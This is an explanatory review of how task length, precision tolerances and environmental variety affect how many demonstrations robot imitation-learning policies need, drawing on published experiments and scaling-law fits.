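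### A rule of thumb for intermediate cases

A simple calculation links these theorems to power-law learning curves. Suppose the error per step falls as a power law in the total number of recorded steps, nH:

$$\varepsilon = c\,(nH)^{-a}$$

Adding up the error over a run of H steps gives

$$H\varepsilon = c\,H^{1-a}\,n^{-a}$$

When this total is small, it is roughly the chance of making any mistake during the run. To keep it fixed as the task gets longer, the number of demonstrations must grow as

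$$n \propto H^{(1-a)/a}$$

| Exponent a | Growth in demonstrations | Demonstrations for a task ten times as long | Total recorded steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | The same number | 10 times as many |
| 0.5 | Linear in H | 10 times as many | 100 times |
| 0.25 | H³ | 1,000 times | 10,000 times |

With an exponent of 1, demonstrations ten times as long cut the error per step to a tenth, which exactly offsets the tenfold increase in chances to fail. With a smaller exponent, the error per step falls by less, so longer tasks need more demonstrations. BabyAI's nine-room level, whose demonstrations are 11 times as long as GoToLocal's, needed about twice as many. By this rule, that would correspond to an exponent between 0.7 and 0.8, but the level also added a maze, and the network trained on it was larger.

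The calculation treats every recorded step as an independent example. At the opposite extreme, a run consists of the same decision repeated H times. A policy that gets the first step wrong then gets them all wrong, so the chance of a run with any mistake is the chance of a mistake on the first step. That chance depends on n alone, because the repeated steps add no information, and the horizon has no effect. Adding up the errors per step would wrongly suggest that n must grow as H^(1/a), because it would count the same mistake H times.

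Foster and colleagues' theorem covers both extremes because it bounds the chance of any disagreement in a run and doesn't assume that steps are independent. For a fixed set of candidate policies, its rate of 1/n matches an exponent of 1. Ross and Bagnell's bound differs from the rule of thumb in two ways. It takes the error per step as given, so it doesn't account for the extra data in longer demonstrations, and it adds a second factor of H for the steps after a mistake. Neither theorem predicts the much smaller exponents that researchers have measured for some neural networks, which are the ones for which the rule gives steep growth.

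### Small errors in continuous actions

An Atari policy chooses from a short list of actions, so it can match the expert exactly. A robot policy outputs numbers such as joint angles, and will almost never match the expert to the last decimal place. It will almost certainly differ from the expert at some point in a run, whatever the horizon, so a bound based on the chance of any disagreement is useless. The robot's performance depends on whether small differences fade or grow during the run.

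An imitator's errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task, according to *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025). An error of 0.1 mm that grows by 5% at each step becomes 13 mm after 100 steps and 1.7 m after 200. Surprisingly, this can happen even in a stable system, where disturbances would die out without any control, and with a smooth, deterministic expert who also keeps the system stable.

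The proof uses two systems, each with an expert that keeps it stable but would destabilize the other. The demonstrations don't contain enough information to tell the systems apart. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but it would imitate the expert poorly. Any smooth, deterministic policy that imitates well therefore destabilizes at least one system, and small errors then grow exponentially. In a simulation of such a system, ordinary behavior cloning eventually did worse than random actions or no control. Diffusion Policy did better, and it improved further when it carried out four or eight actions at a time.

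Exponential growth in error can become exponential growth in data. If the error on the expert's own runs falls as n^(−α), and a rollout multiplies it by C^H, keeping the result constant requires

$$n \propto C^{H/\alpha}$$

With C = 1.05 and α = 0.5, every 50 additional steps multiply the number of demonstrations by about 130.

This is a worst case, and it did not appear in Walker2d, which has continuous actions. Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that plain behavior cloning has limited compounding error if the expert keeps the system stable and the demonstrations vary enough around their usual path. But they prove that if a system is unstable without control, no algorithm is guaranteed to avoid exponential growth when it learns only from the expert's normal runs.

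### Action chunking and deliberate disturbances

Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, prove that two common practices can prevent this exponential growth. One is action chunking, which means carrying out several predicted actions between observations. If the system is stable without feedback, a deviation shrinks between observations, and with long enough chunks it shrinks more than the policy's reaction can enlarge it. The error in a rollout is then at most a constant times the error on the expert's runs, and the constant doesn't depend on the horizon. The necessary chunk length grows only with the logarithm of the quantities that describe the system's stability and the policy's sensitivity.

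Action chunking works only if the policy carries out the whole chunk of actions it predicts. Zhang and colleagues trained policies on 100 demonstrations of a simulated task in which a robot assembles a frame and hangs a tool on it. Success rose sharply when the policies executed slightly more of their predicted actions, while the number of actions predicted mattered much less. A fast low-level controller followed the target positions sent to the robot and provided the stability that the theorem requires. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot without such a controller, action chunking made performance much worse.

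For unstable systems, the second practice is to add random noise to the expert's actions as they are executed, but record the actions the expert intended. The noise pushes the system off its usual path, and the next recorded actions show how to recover. The noise has the largest effect in the directions where errors grow fastest, so the demonstrations contain the most examples of recovery in those directions. When half of the demonstrations contain noise, the rollout error is at most proportional to the horizon times the error on the demonstrations. The proof requires smooth dynamics and an expert who can recover from small disturbances.

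On HalfCheetah, this method matched DAgger even though the team collected all its data at once. Recording the noisy actions instead of the intended ones ruined the policy. A mixture of clean and noisy runs worked best, but the proportions mattered little once there were enough noisy runs. Zhang and colleagues warn that random disturbances may be undesirable for delicate robot work.

Researchers still disagree about why action chunking helps real robot policies. Zeng and colleagues attribute most of the benefit to the expert's memory. They compared scripted experts with and without memory on four simulated tasks, using at least 200 demonstrations. When the expert had no memory, policies that took in a new observation after every action succeeded most often, and success mostly fell as the chunks got longer. On a furniture-assembly task, adding corrections with a version of DAgger changed the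 best chunk length much less than changing the expert did.

This conflicts with Zhang and colleagues' tool-hanging result, where the expert also had no memory. Zeng and colleagues suggest two explanations. The first is that with only 100 demonstrations, the policy may have made larger errors, so compounding mattered more. The second is that the expert succeeded only about 70% of the time, and removing its failures can make the remaining demonstrations look as if they came from an expert with memory. If the first explanation is correct, action chunking is most valuable when data is scarce. In Zeng and colleagues' own tests, giving policies a long enough history removed the benefit of chunking entirely, and those policies did better than short-memory policies that used chunking.

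### Long demonstrations in practice

Outside the experiments with adjustable horizons, researchers usually compare different tasks, which differ in more than length. *Beyond Policy Patches* (2026) reports on a long task in which a two-armed robot clears a table. The robot succeeded in 6 of 30 trials (20.0%) with 100 demonstrations, 8 of 30 (26.7%) with 150, and 9 of 30 (30.0%) with 300. Chance could easily produce differences this small, so the true benefit of tripling the data could be anywhere from zero to substantial.

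Dang, Just and Jia (2026), in *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*, kept the tasks fixed and varied how much of each demonstration they used. They used a stronger model's demonstrations to train an 8-billion-parameter language model to solve computing tasks by typing commands into a terminal. They cut each demonstration off after a set number of tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model processes, and tested the resulting agents eight times on every task in Terminal-Bench, a standard benchmark.

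| Tokens kept per demonstration | Successful attempts | Tasks solved at least once | Tasks solved in six or more of eight attempts | Training time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 78 | 24 | 4 | 10 |
| 8,192 | 97 | 25 | 8 | 22 |
| 12,288 | 111 | 29 | 9 | 35 |
| 16,384 | 110 | 26 | 9 | 51 |

Training on the first 12,288 tokens helped, but including the next 4,096 increased training time without increasing successes. Agents trained on the shortest versions tended to stop too early, while those trained on the longest tended to continue for too long. Successful runs averaged 12.7 rounds of interaction with the longest versions, compared with 10.8 at the 12,288-token cutoff.

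Dang and colleagues explain the plateau as a balance between two errors. Short versions leave out later behavior, such as recovering from a failed command. Longer versions include it, but by then each run has a different history, so the same number of demonstrations covers the possible situations more thinly. Under the rule of thumb above, every additional step is equally useful, but these results suggest that late steps can be much less useful.

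The team then trained in two stages, first on the short versions and then on the later parts to which the first-stage model assigned the highest probability. At the 16,384-token cutoff, this raised successful attempts from 110 to 126. With half of the long-horizon data, the agent succeeded in 122 attempts, and training took 23% less time. On a newer version of the benchmark, successful attempts rose from 64 to 73.

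## Tighter tolerances

Precision is easier to isolate than task length. In *The Curse of Precision*, Xu and colleagues treated the tolerance, such as the clearance around a peg, as a continuous variable. They used the same method, a diffusion policy trained by behavior cloning, in more than 100 training runs on three simulated tasks.

### The power law and the precision law

At each tolerance, Xu and colleagues trained policies on several dataset sizes and fitted the usual power law, b × N^(−a), to the failure rate. A tighter hole makes peg insertion harder to begin with and also slows improvement as demonstrations are added. The exponent a falls from 0.72 with a clearance of 10 mm to 0.19 with a clearance of 4 mm, so halving the failure rate takes 2.6 times as many demonstrations at 10 mm and about 38 times as many at 4 mm.

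They then chose a target success rate, calculated from each power law how many demonstrations would reach it, and related that number to the tolerance P:

$$\log N = \frac{m}{P - c} + n$$

The constants m and n set the steepness and height of the curve. The constant c is the limit precision, in millimetres. As P shrinks toward c, the fraction and the number of demonstrations needed both grow without bound. Below c, no amount of data would be enough. The table gives the number of demonstrations needed for 90% success on the peg task, calculated from the fitted power laws.

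| Clearance | Demonstrations for 90% success | Increase over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 10 mm | 3,300 | |
| 7 mm | 10,000 | 3 times |
| 6 mm | 36,000 | 3.6 times |
| 5 mm | 200,000 | 5.6 times |
| 4 mm | 25 million | 125 times |

These figures assume that the paper's logarithms are base 2. The paper doesn't state the base, but base 2 makes its two tables of results roughly agree. With natural logarithms, the 10 mm requirement would be about 29,000 instead of 3,300.

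How many more demonstrations a tighter hole requires also depends on the target success rate. By the same power laws, 50% success takes about 350 demonstrations at 10 mm and about 5,000 at 4 mm. Going from 10 mm to 4 mm thus multiplies the number of demonstrations needed by about 15 for 50% success and by about 7,500 for 90% success.

### What moves the limit

Xu and colleagues regard c as a property of the whole system, including its sensors and its expert, not just the peg and hole. To test this, they changed one part of the peg experiment at a time and refitted the law.

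| System | Limit c |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 2.35 mm |
| Without the wrist camera | 3.85 mm |
| With a more direct expert | 1.27 mm |
| With less random variation | 1.00 mm |

Without the wrist camera, a 4 mm clearance is only 0.15 mm above the limit. Wrist cameras also help in other studies, but by very different amounts. In *TAVIS* (2026), a benchmark for robots that can move their heads to look around, removing the wrist cameras lowered average success from 47.1% to 27.5%. In *Spatially Conditioned Diffusion Policy* (2026), adding one barely changed average success over six tasks (82.5% to 83.4%). Success rose from 91.7% to 100% on assembly and from 81.7% to 93.3% on insertion by hand, but fell on simple picking and placing. This pattern fits the idea that a close view matters most for fine alignment.

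*EyeRobot 2.0* (2026) compared policies in simulation and on hardware, and found signs that wrist cameras help less on a real robot than in simulation. On the real robot, policies with wrist cameras failed badly at stages where the held object blocked the view, including an insertion.

### Why a better expert can be a worse teacher

More surprisingly, policies trained on a cautious scripted expert had a much higher limit than policies trained on a more direct one, even though Xu and colleagues kept only the direct script's successful runs. The cautious script, which is the baseline expert, makes two corrective alignment moves at the entrance of the hole before it pushes the peg in. At 5 mm it succeeds about 98% of the time. The direct script inserts the peg in a single attempt and succeeds only about half the time.

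Xu and colleagues attribute this to ambiguity. At the entrance of the hole, the camera images look much the same before, between and after the two corrections, but the expert's next action is different each time. A policy with no memory of its earlier actions is therefore trained on conflicting examples for nearly identical images. The researchers note that giving the policy a history of observations could also solve this, but cleaner demonstrations do so without a new network.

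Human experts create the same problem when they hesitate. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) examines demonstrations of opening a drawer, in which people paused around step 80. A policy that used only the current state predicted actions about as well as one that acted on older observations, except around the pause, where its error was much higher. *Exploiting Policy Idling for Dexterous Manipulation* (2025) finds that pauses and small movements in expert data often mark the moments that need precision, and that trained policies tend to get stuck there. If so, ambiguity is concentrated in the part of the task with the tightest tolerance.

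Slower, less fluent demonstrations seem to help more on hard tasks than on easy ones. In *Perfect Demo Makes Poor Teacher*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had people teleoperate a two-armed robot through six tasks, from stacking bowls to opening a lock, with 100 demonstrations per task. For one dataset, the operators worked as fluently as they could. For the other, they slowed down near contact, made small corrections and sometimes approached off-center on purpose. The slower demonstrations raised overall success from 50.0% to 64.4%. They made little difference on the two easiest tasks (27 successes in 30 trials against 28), but raised successes on the two hardest from 2 in 30 to 9 in 30. Training more often on the critical moments of the fluent demonstrations raised overall success to only 56.7%, so Liu and colleagues attribute most of the gain to the new situations in the slower demonstrations,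 not to the extra weight on critical moments.

The two findings are compatible if the effect of a correction depends on whether the observation determines it. When an operator approaches off-center and then moves back, the demonstration pairs a camera image of the error with the operator's response. The cautious script's two moves seem to depend more on how many it has already made, which no single image shows. Nobody has tested this explanation by varying the two kinds of correction separately.

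A time limit on rollouts can also make a slow expert look worse than it is. On the task of fitting a nut over a rod, Guo and colleagues traced most of the gap between their stronger and weaker operators to policies that finished late. Raising the time limit from 25 to 100 seconds reduced the weaker operators' data requirement from 1.55 to 1.11 times that of the stronger ones. Xu and colleagues' cautious script also takes longer, so late completion could explain part of its higher limit. Guo and colleagues also found that a dataset drawn half from each group needed 13% more demonstrations than the groups' separate values predicted, and a longer time limit did not remove this excess. They did not establish the cause, but mixed styles could make demonstrations harder to learn from, much as unexplained corrections could.

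### Less variation, more precision

In the baseline, Xu and colleagues randomized the objects' positions, orientations and sizes, as well as the hole's size and its position on the face of the box. When they varied only the objects' positions, the limit fell to 1.00 mm, the lowest of the four. The policy still needed vision to guide its movements, but it had fewer situations to learn.

Ankile, Simeonov and colleagues (2024), in *From Imitation to Refinement*, found a similar effect in simulated furniture assembly with policies trained on 50 demonstrations per task. When parts started within 1.5 cm of their usual places, a diffusion policy attached a table leg 54% of the time. When parts started up to 5 cm away, and the demonstrations covered the same range, it succeeded 26% of the time. On a harder task, assembling a round table, the rates were 12% and 4%. A team can therefore succeed more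 often with the same number of demonstrations by controlling where the parts start, as many factories already do.

### When the network is too small

In Roll Ball, another of Xu and colleagues' three tasks, the arm has to roll a ball to a target. At first, success stayed low and did not improve predictably with more data. A power law fit the results poorly, with an R² of 0.22. R² measures how much of the variation in the results a curve accounts for, and 1 is a perfect fit. They then enlarged the denoiser, the part of a diffusion policy that turns random noise into actions, by raising its base width from 64 to 256, and R² rose to 0.99.

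Below some model size, more demonstrations are nearly useless, but two network sizes are too few to locate this threshold or tell whether it is sharp. The peg task's 2.35 mm limit may also come partly from the network, which could be large enough to produce a clean power law but too small for the finest alignment. When precision plateaus, it makes sense to try a larger model before collecting more data, since one training run usually costs less than thousands of demonstrations.

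### How well the data support the law

Across the four versions of the peg experiment and targets of 50%, 70% and 90%, the precision law fits with an R² between 0.968 and 0.997. These figures are weaker evidence for the law than they look. Xu and colleagues chose the value of c that gave the best fit, so the curve has three adjustable constants and only a handful of tolerances to match. The fits for the three targets also aren't independent, because they all start from the same trained policies and power laws.

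Most of the large requirements are extrapolations. The paper's example dataset sizes run from 200 to 2,000 demonstrations, and even the 3,300 needed at 10 mm is outside that range. At 4 mm, the fitted power law gives a success rate of about 7% with 200 demonstrations and 40% with 2,000. The requirement for 90% success is valid only if the power law holds over a further 12,500-fold increase in data. If the exponent at 4 mm were 0.17 instead of 0.19, and the curve still gave 40% success with 2,000 demonstrations, the requirement would triple to about 75 million.

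Each point comes from one training run, so the error in the exponents is unknown. In *On the Utility of Pre-Trained Visual Representations for Policy Learning*, Kim, Jayaraman and Posa (2026) studied a similar simulated peg task. They trained five policies for each dataset size, each on a different random selection of demonstrations, and tested the chosen checkpoints on 300 new rollouts. They report that the selection of demonstrations often affected performance more than the random seed did, especially with little data. Repeating Xu and colleagues' experiment with new demonstrations could therefore give noticeably different exponents.

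Other curves can be tried on the five requirements for 90% success in the table above. If N grew exponentially as the clearance shrank, R² (calculated on the logarithm of N) would be 0.73. A power law in the clearance does better, at 0.84, and the precision law with c at 2.35 mm reaches 0.995. But this formula does just as well:

$$\log N = \frac{m}{P^{3}} + n$$

The cubic fit has an R² of 0.999 and comes within about 17% of every figure in the table. It puts no limit above zero on clearance, so any clearance is achievable with enough data. The cube has no theoretical basis and fits only because it bends upward fast enough. Since a curve without a limit fits this closely, the figures cannot establish whether a limit exists.

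The five figures also do not determine the limit c precisely, since any value from 2.0 to 3.2 mm gives the precision law an R² of at least 0.987. The shift to 3.85 mm without the wrist camera looks large enough to be real, but the difference between 1.27 mm and 1.00 mm could easily be noise. The evidence for such steep growth also depends heavily on the figure for the 4 mm requirement, which is the longest extrapolation of the five. An ordinary power law in the clearance fits the other four with an R² of 0.92.

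The choice of curve hardly matters for planning a project. At 3 mm, the precision law predicts a need for about 10^15 demonstrations and the cubic formula about 10^13, and nobody could collect that many. The choice matters more for diagnosis, which is the use Xu and colleagues recommend. They suggest testing a failing system at looser tolerances. If success declines along the expected curve, the system is approaching its limit and needs better sensors or cleaner demonstrations. If success is erratic, there is probably a bug. This comparison is useful whichever formula is right, but the fitted c is too uncertain to use as a specification.

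The limit may also differ between targets. Suppose a robot with unlimited data aligns the peg to within 2 mm 50% of the time and to within 3 mm 90% of the time. Its limit would be 2 mm for a 50% target and 3 mm for a 90% target. Yet Xu and colleagues report the same c for all three targets. Either their system's remaining errors vary unusually little in size, or the estimates of c are too imprecise to show the difference.

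### Tighter holes on real robots

Xu and colleagues ran all their experiments in simulation. Two groups have tightened the clearance on physical robots, but neither measured how this changes the number of demonstrations needed.

Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reach to Insert*, tested an arm on picking up and inserting metal pegs of five shapes, with 15 trials per shape. Imitation learning alone succeeded in 76% of trials at 1.5 mm clearance, 24% at 0.25 mm and none at 0.05 mm. This steep decline agrees with the simulations. But the arm achieved the 76% rate at a clearance well below the 2.35 mm limit of Xu and colleagues' baseline, so that limit cannot be applied to another robot.

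In *ReTac-ACT*, Ruan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) reduced the clearance between a peg and a round hole from 3 mm to 0.1 mm, with 50 to 100 demonstrations for each clearance and 20 trials per policy. The success rate of ACT, using cameras alone, fell from 40% to 15%, and that of Diffusion Policy fell from 20% to zero. A version of ACT that also received images from touch sensors in the fingertips fell from 90% to 80%. Much of its advantage came from grasping the peg, which ACT failed to do in 40% of trials at every clearance and the touch-sensing policy never failed to do. Among trials with a successful grasp, ACT's success rate still fell from about two-thirds to a quarter.

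The policy needed to combine touch with vision to benefit from the sensor. When Ruan and colleagues removed the part of the network that lets the two signals inform each other, success at 3 mm dropped from 90% to 5%, below ACT's success rate without touch. Kim and colleagues also found that the benefit of extra information depended on how the policy obtained it. In their simulation, a policy given the true location and shape of the surfaces near contact beat the baseline at 3, 9 and 15 mm, with the largest gains at the two tighter tolerances and with 30 or 50 demonstrations. When a trained model had to estimate the same information from a camera image, the advantage on the peg task disappeared, probably because the peg hid the relevant surfaces.

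These results support Xu and colleagues' claim that sensors change how precise a system can be. A hardware study would have to vary the clearance and the number of demonstrations together to test the law itself.

### Plateaus with far more data

Ankile and colleagues instead kept the tolerance fixed and added data until it stopped helping. They could collect this much data because their demonstrations came from a policy trained by reinforcement learning in simulation. On the table-leg task, success was 78% with 10,000 demonstrations and 80% with 100,000. On the round table, success leveled off at 56%. The policies that gave the demonstrations succeeded 98% and 94% of the time, respectively, so their success rates did not limit the results.

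This plateau is flatter than any of the peg power laws predict. Even with an exponent of 0.19, the lowest of the peg values above, ten times the data would have cut failures on the table leg from 22% to 14%. They fell only to 20%, and with 1,024 rollouts per test, chance is unlikely to explain the gap. If the peg curves flatten in the same way somewhere beyond 2,000 demonstrations, even 25 million would not be enough at 4 mm. Ankile and colleagues caution that human demonstrations might give a different curve.

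Most failures Ankile and colleagues observed were small misalignments. Typically, the policy pushed the leg down slightly too early, and the leg shifted in the gripper into a grasp that appeared in none of the demonstrations. Collecting the expert's corrections with DAgger raised the maximum success rate to about 90% on the table leg and 71% on the round table. They blame part of the remaining gap on action chunking, since a policy that carries out eight actions without a new observation can't react when the leg catches on the rim of the hole.

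Reliability can also level off on a task that doesn't need millimetre accuracy. In *Scaling Bimanual Household Manipulation from 1,500 hours of Demonstrations to On-Policy Corrections* (2026), a real robot folded clothes successfully 34% of the time after training on 30 hours of demonstrations, 84% after 120 hours and 82% after 160 hours (8,000 demonstrations). The paper attributes the remaining failures to states that the policy gets into but the demonstrators don't, as Ankile and colleagues do.

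Learning by trial and error covers those states and exceeds the limits of imitation on the same hardware. Ankile and colleagues added a small network, trained by reinforcement learning, that adjusts every action of a policy trained on 50 demonstrations. Success rose from 54% to 98% on the table leg and from 5% to 99% on a peg task. On Meng and colleagues' robot, reinforcement learning with touch feedback and occasional human help raised success from 24% to 95% at 0.25 mm, and from zero to 67% at 0.05 mm. *InsertAnything* (Ma, Meng and colleagues, 2026) used no demonstrations. Its policy learned in simulation to adjust its movements to the forces on the fingertips, then inserted real pegs with a clearance of 0.02 mm. Its task was easier in one respect, because the policy started with the peg in the gripper and an estimate of the hole's position, while Xu and colleagues' policies had to find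 the hole from images.

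## More environments and objects

A robot that pours water well in the laboratory often fails in an unfamiliar kitchen, where the motion is almost the same but the bottle's shape, the lighting and the objects on the table are different. The task is harder because one skill has to work in a wider range of conditions. Xu and colleagues call this range "breadth" and consider it largely independent of precision, since a robot can cope with many rooms and still fail to insert a peg into a tight hole. The two are not entirely separate, because their own policies became less precise when more of the scene varied.

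### One task in many places

*Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* gives the most detailed measurements of the effect of adding environments and objects. Lin and colleagues collected over 40,000 demonstrations and ran more than 15,000 rollouts on a real robot, mostly on two tasks. In one, the robot picks up a bottle, pours water into a mug and sets the bottle on a red coaster. In the other, it places a computer mouse on a mouse pad, facing forward. The demonstrators used a handheld gripper that records images and its own movement, so they could work in ordinary places without bringing a robot.

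For each task, the team built three datasets: 32 objects in one environment, one object in 32 environments, and 32 environments each with its own object. They collected about 120 demonstrations for each object or environment. They then trained policies on 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 objects or environments, using between one thirty-second and all of the demonstrations for them. They tested every policy on objects or environments absent from training. The team counted lighting, background and clutter together as the "environment" because they wanted to know how policies perform when all of these change at once.

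With all the demonstrations included, the gap between the policy's score and a perfect score roughly followed a power law in the number of objects, environments or pairs:

| What varies | Exponent, pouring | Exponent, mouse | Increase that halves the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 0.70 | 0.70 | 2.7 times for both |
| Environments | 0.84 | 0.47 | 2.3 times (pouring), 4.4 times (mouse) |
| Environment-object pairs | 0.58 | 0.68 | 3.3 times (pouring), 2.8 times (mouse) |

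These exponents are for the number of different objects and environments, so they are not comparable with exponents for the number of demonstrations. Generalizing to new objects was easier than generalizing to new environments. Eight training objects were enough for a score above 0.8 on both tasks, and 32 for a score above 0.9.

The results also depend on pretraining the image network on other pictures. When Lin and colleagues trained the same network from scratch, the pouring score fell from 0.90 to 0.03.

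### Where repetition stops helping

When the team kept the environments and objects fixed and added demonstrations, the score rose quickly and then levelled off. With 8, 16 and 32 environment-object pairs, it levelled off at about 400, 800 and 1,600 demonstrations respectively, or about 50 per pair. The team doubled the dataset size from one test to the next, so that figure is accurate only to within about a factor of two.

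The largest dataset had 16 environments with four objects in each. Performance again levelled off at about 800 of the more than 6,400 demonstrations, or about 50 per environment and 12 or 13 per object. This suggests that the plateau depends more on the number of environments than on the number of objects.

Another comparison from the same dataset keeps the number of objects and demonstrations roughly constant. Policies trained on four environments with four objects each scored 0.52 on pouring and 0.55 on the mouse task, while policies trained on 16 environments with one object each scored 0.74 and 0.70. Extra objects per environment helped when there were few environments. In a single environment, using four objects instead of one raised the pouring score from 0.14 to 0.36, but with 16 environments the extra objects made no difference. Lin and colleagues therefore recommend collecting demonstrations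 in as many environments as possible, with a new object in each.

A similar pattern appears in surveys that question several people in each of several towns. Suppose a researcher estimates an average from M towns with K people in each. The variance of the estimate is

$$\frac{\sigma_b^2}{M} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{MK}$$

where σ_b² is the variation between towns and σ_w² is the variation within a town. Questioning more people per town shrinks only the second term. If σ_w² is five times σ_b², going from 50 to 100 people per town lowers the variance by less than 5%, while doubling the number of towns halves it. The value of K at which more people stop helping depends on the ratio of the two variances and not on M. This matches the finding that the plateau came at about 50 demonstrations per pair, whether there were 8 pairs or 32.

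The formula can't predict the figure of 50, because a policy does more than estimate an average, but the cause is probably similar. In one kitchen, the position of the window or the color of the tiles may happen to correlate with the correct action, and the policy can learn to rely on it. Another hundred demonstrations in that kitchen would contain the same correlation, but a few from a second kitchen would break it.

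### How far the laws can be trusted

The team tested its recipe on two new tasks, folding a towel and unplugging a charger. They used 32 environment-object pairs with 50 demonstrations each, and four people collected the data for both tasks in one afternoon. In eight new environments with new objects, the policies succeeded 87.5% of the time at folding the towel and 90% at unplugging the charger. The recipe therefore works for other tasks of similar difficulty, although the team expects that more dexterous tasks may need more than 50 demonstrations per pair. The test provides little evidence about the power laws, because it used only one dataset size.

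The forecast that a score of 0.99 on the mouse task would take 1,191 pairs is still untested. With 50 demonstrations per pair, that would be about 60,000 demonstrations instead of 1,600. The forecast comes from a fit to six points, which assumes that the gap between the score and 1 can shrink toward zero. If the gap could never fall below 0.005, the same formula would give about 3,300 pairs, and if it could never fall below 0.01, no number of pairs would be enough.

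The forecast could also be too high. At 32 pairs, the fitted lines give scores of about 0.86 for pouring and 0.88 for the mouse task, but the final policies scored 0.92 and 0.93. The gap may therefore shrink faster than a power law.

Another reason for caution is that the fits differ between tasks on whether new objects increase the amount of data needed to reach a score of 0.99. For the mouse task, they predict that a policy needs about 13,000 environments if the object is familiar, but only 1,191 environment-object pairs if both are new. For pouring, they predict about 290 environments and 3,200 pairs. Training on varied objects might make each environment more informative, but that should help on both tasks. More likely, the exponents are too uncertain for such a long extrapolation.

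*Choose What to Manipulate* gives an idea of how uncertain these exponents are. In its experiment, a detector draws a box around the object the robot should handle. The team trained 76 policies on up to 16 kinds of object and tested each in 480 trials with unseen objects in an unseen environment. The power-law exponents for the two tasks were 0.76 and 0.72, close to Lin and colleagues' 0.70 for objects, but the 95% intervals run from about 0.5 to nearly 1. An exponential curve fit best on both tasks, and under that curve very high scores would take far fewer objects than under a power law.

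The paper's recipe is similar, with about 16 kinds of object and 50 demonstrations of each. The choice of objects also mattered. Among 20 random sets of eight objects, those with more varied shapes gave better policies for throwing away rubbish, where shapes differ a lot. Shape variety made less difference for fetching drinks.

A thousand places would be a lot for a robot dataset. DROID, a large dataset of robot demonstrations, covers 564 scenes and took 50 people a year to collect, according to Amirian, Sprecher and colleagues (2026) in *HubEgo-100K*. They built their own dataset in response to the amount of work this takes. It contains 10,124 hours of video, recorded in 15,548 environments by phones that people wore on their heads while they worked. The videos contain no robot actions, and the first release does not include a test of whether they improve a policy.

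### Which kind of variety to collect

Since everything about an environment changes at once in Lin and colleagues' data, their laws can't tell a team whether to vary the lighting or the camera angle. Zha, Badithela and colleagues (2025), in *Guiding Data Collection via Factored Scaling Curves*, estimate the value of each factor separately. They start with a small dataset in which each demonstration changes one thing about a standard scene, such as the table texture, the lighting, the camera position or the height of the table. They then repeat three steps for each factor:

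1. They remove all the demonstrations that vary this factor.
2. They put them back a few at a time, train a policy at each stage and measure its success in the range of conditions they care about.
3. They fit a power law to the results, for which four stages are often enough, and extend it to predict the effect of collecting more demonstrations of this kind.

The fitted curve is

$$\text{success rate} = 1 - a\,(n + m)^{-b}$$

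where n is the number of demonstrations that vary the factor and m is the number of all the others. The constants a and b are different for each factor. The factor with the steepest predicted rise gets the whole budget for new data. To save training runs, Zha and colleagues usually put the factors in pairs and fit one curve per pair, which takes 12 policies for five factors.

The method uses the curves to choose which demonstrations to add, rather than adding them wherever the policy is weakest. A policy may do badly when the camera moves and still gain little from more demonstrations with a moved camera. On five simulated tasks, adding 100 demonstrations chosen by the curves brought average success to 66.9%, compared with 58.5% when all 100 went to the weakest factor and 55.4% when they were split equally among the factors. On a real robot, the method raised success by up to 26% over the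 alternatives.

Concentrating the demonstrations helps only if one curve is clearly steeper. When the robot's task was to put a mouse in a drawer, devoting all 100 demonstrations to table texture and lighting gave 66.7% success, twice the rate from spreading them in proportion to the predicted gains. On a simulated pick-and-place task, where the curves were nearly equal, spreading them did better (70.2% against 62.0%).

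On the drawer task, a curve fitted to results with 0 to 60 demonstrations closely predicted the results with 80 and 160. But the team tested each policy on the real robot only about 15 times, so each result is uncertain by more than 20 percentage points either way, and part of the agreement must be luck. The team also found the predictions less precise for large budgets. A version that needs no robot trials, and instead measures how similar the network's internal representations of the test and training images are, guided data collection almost as well.

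In *Teach and Grow*, Nie, Liu and Wang (2026) point out that a policy can see each physical factor vary without seeing most of the combinations. Eight factors with four settings each have 65,536 combinations, but changing one factor at a time from a standard scene covers only 25 of them. In Zha and colleagues' real-robot experiments, success still improved when each demonstration varied one factor and the tests varied several together, which suggests that a policy does not need to see most of the combinations.

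In *Invariance Co-training for Robot Visual Generalization* (2025), increasing the number of training environments from 100 to 10,000 raised the success rate with new camera angles from 27% to 43%. The paper suggests that handling new camera angles may require more varied data than handling changes in lighting or distracting objects.

### Policies for many tasks

Lin and colleagues trained a separate policy for each task. *π0.5* (2025), which introduced the pretrained policy of that name, studies a mobile robot that tidies kitchens and bedrooms in homes it has never been in. The team varied the number of locations in the training data from 3 to 104. According to Amirian and colleagues, the number of distinct samples stayed fixed as locations were added. Performance generally improved with more locations, and the version trained on 104 did about as well as one trained on data from the test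 homes.

This worked only when combined with data from other robots and the web. Without that data, performance was much worse, even for a policy trained on the test homes. The number of homes a policy needs therefore depends on its pretraining, much as Lin and colleagues' results depended on a pretrained image network.

In *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025) kept the amount of pretraining data constant and varied what it contained. From a dataset of a million demonstrations by one type of robot, they drew three samples, each a tenth of the data. The first came from a tenth of the scenes, the second from the tenth of the tasks most relevant to the test, and the third from every task. After further training on four test tasks, the policies scored 0.33, 0.36 and 0.46, respectively. The sample from every task led to the highest score,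 although 59.2% of its demonstrations contained the skills that the test required, compared with 71.1% in the sample of relevant tasks.

In tests with new objects and surroundings, restricting the scenes lowered the score by 0.13 points, and restricting the tasks lowered it by 0.08. The team concludes that variety of scenes matters more than variety of skills for handling new conditions. Each policy had only 40 trials per condition, so the size of the difference between the two effects is uncertain.

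Adding data still helped when variety was preserved, but slowly. The score rose from 0.47 with 100,000 pretraining demonstrations to 0.58 with a million. Shi and colleagues fitted a power law with an exponent of 0.08, so halving the remaining gap to a score of 1 would take nearly 6,000 times as much data. The exponent is rough, since the fit has only four points and one of them is a policy with no pretraining. The other three give an exponent of about 0.10, or roughly 1,000 times as much data.

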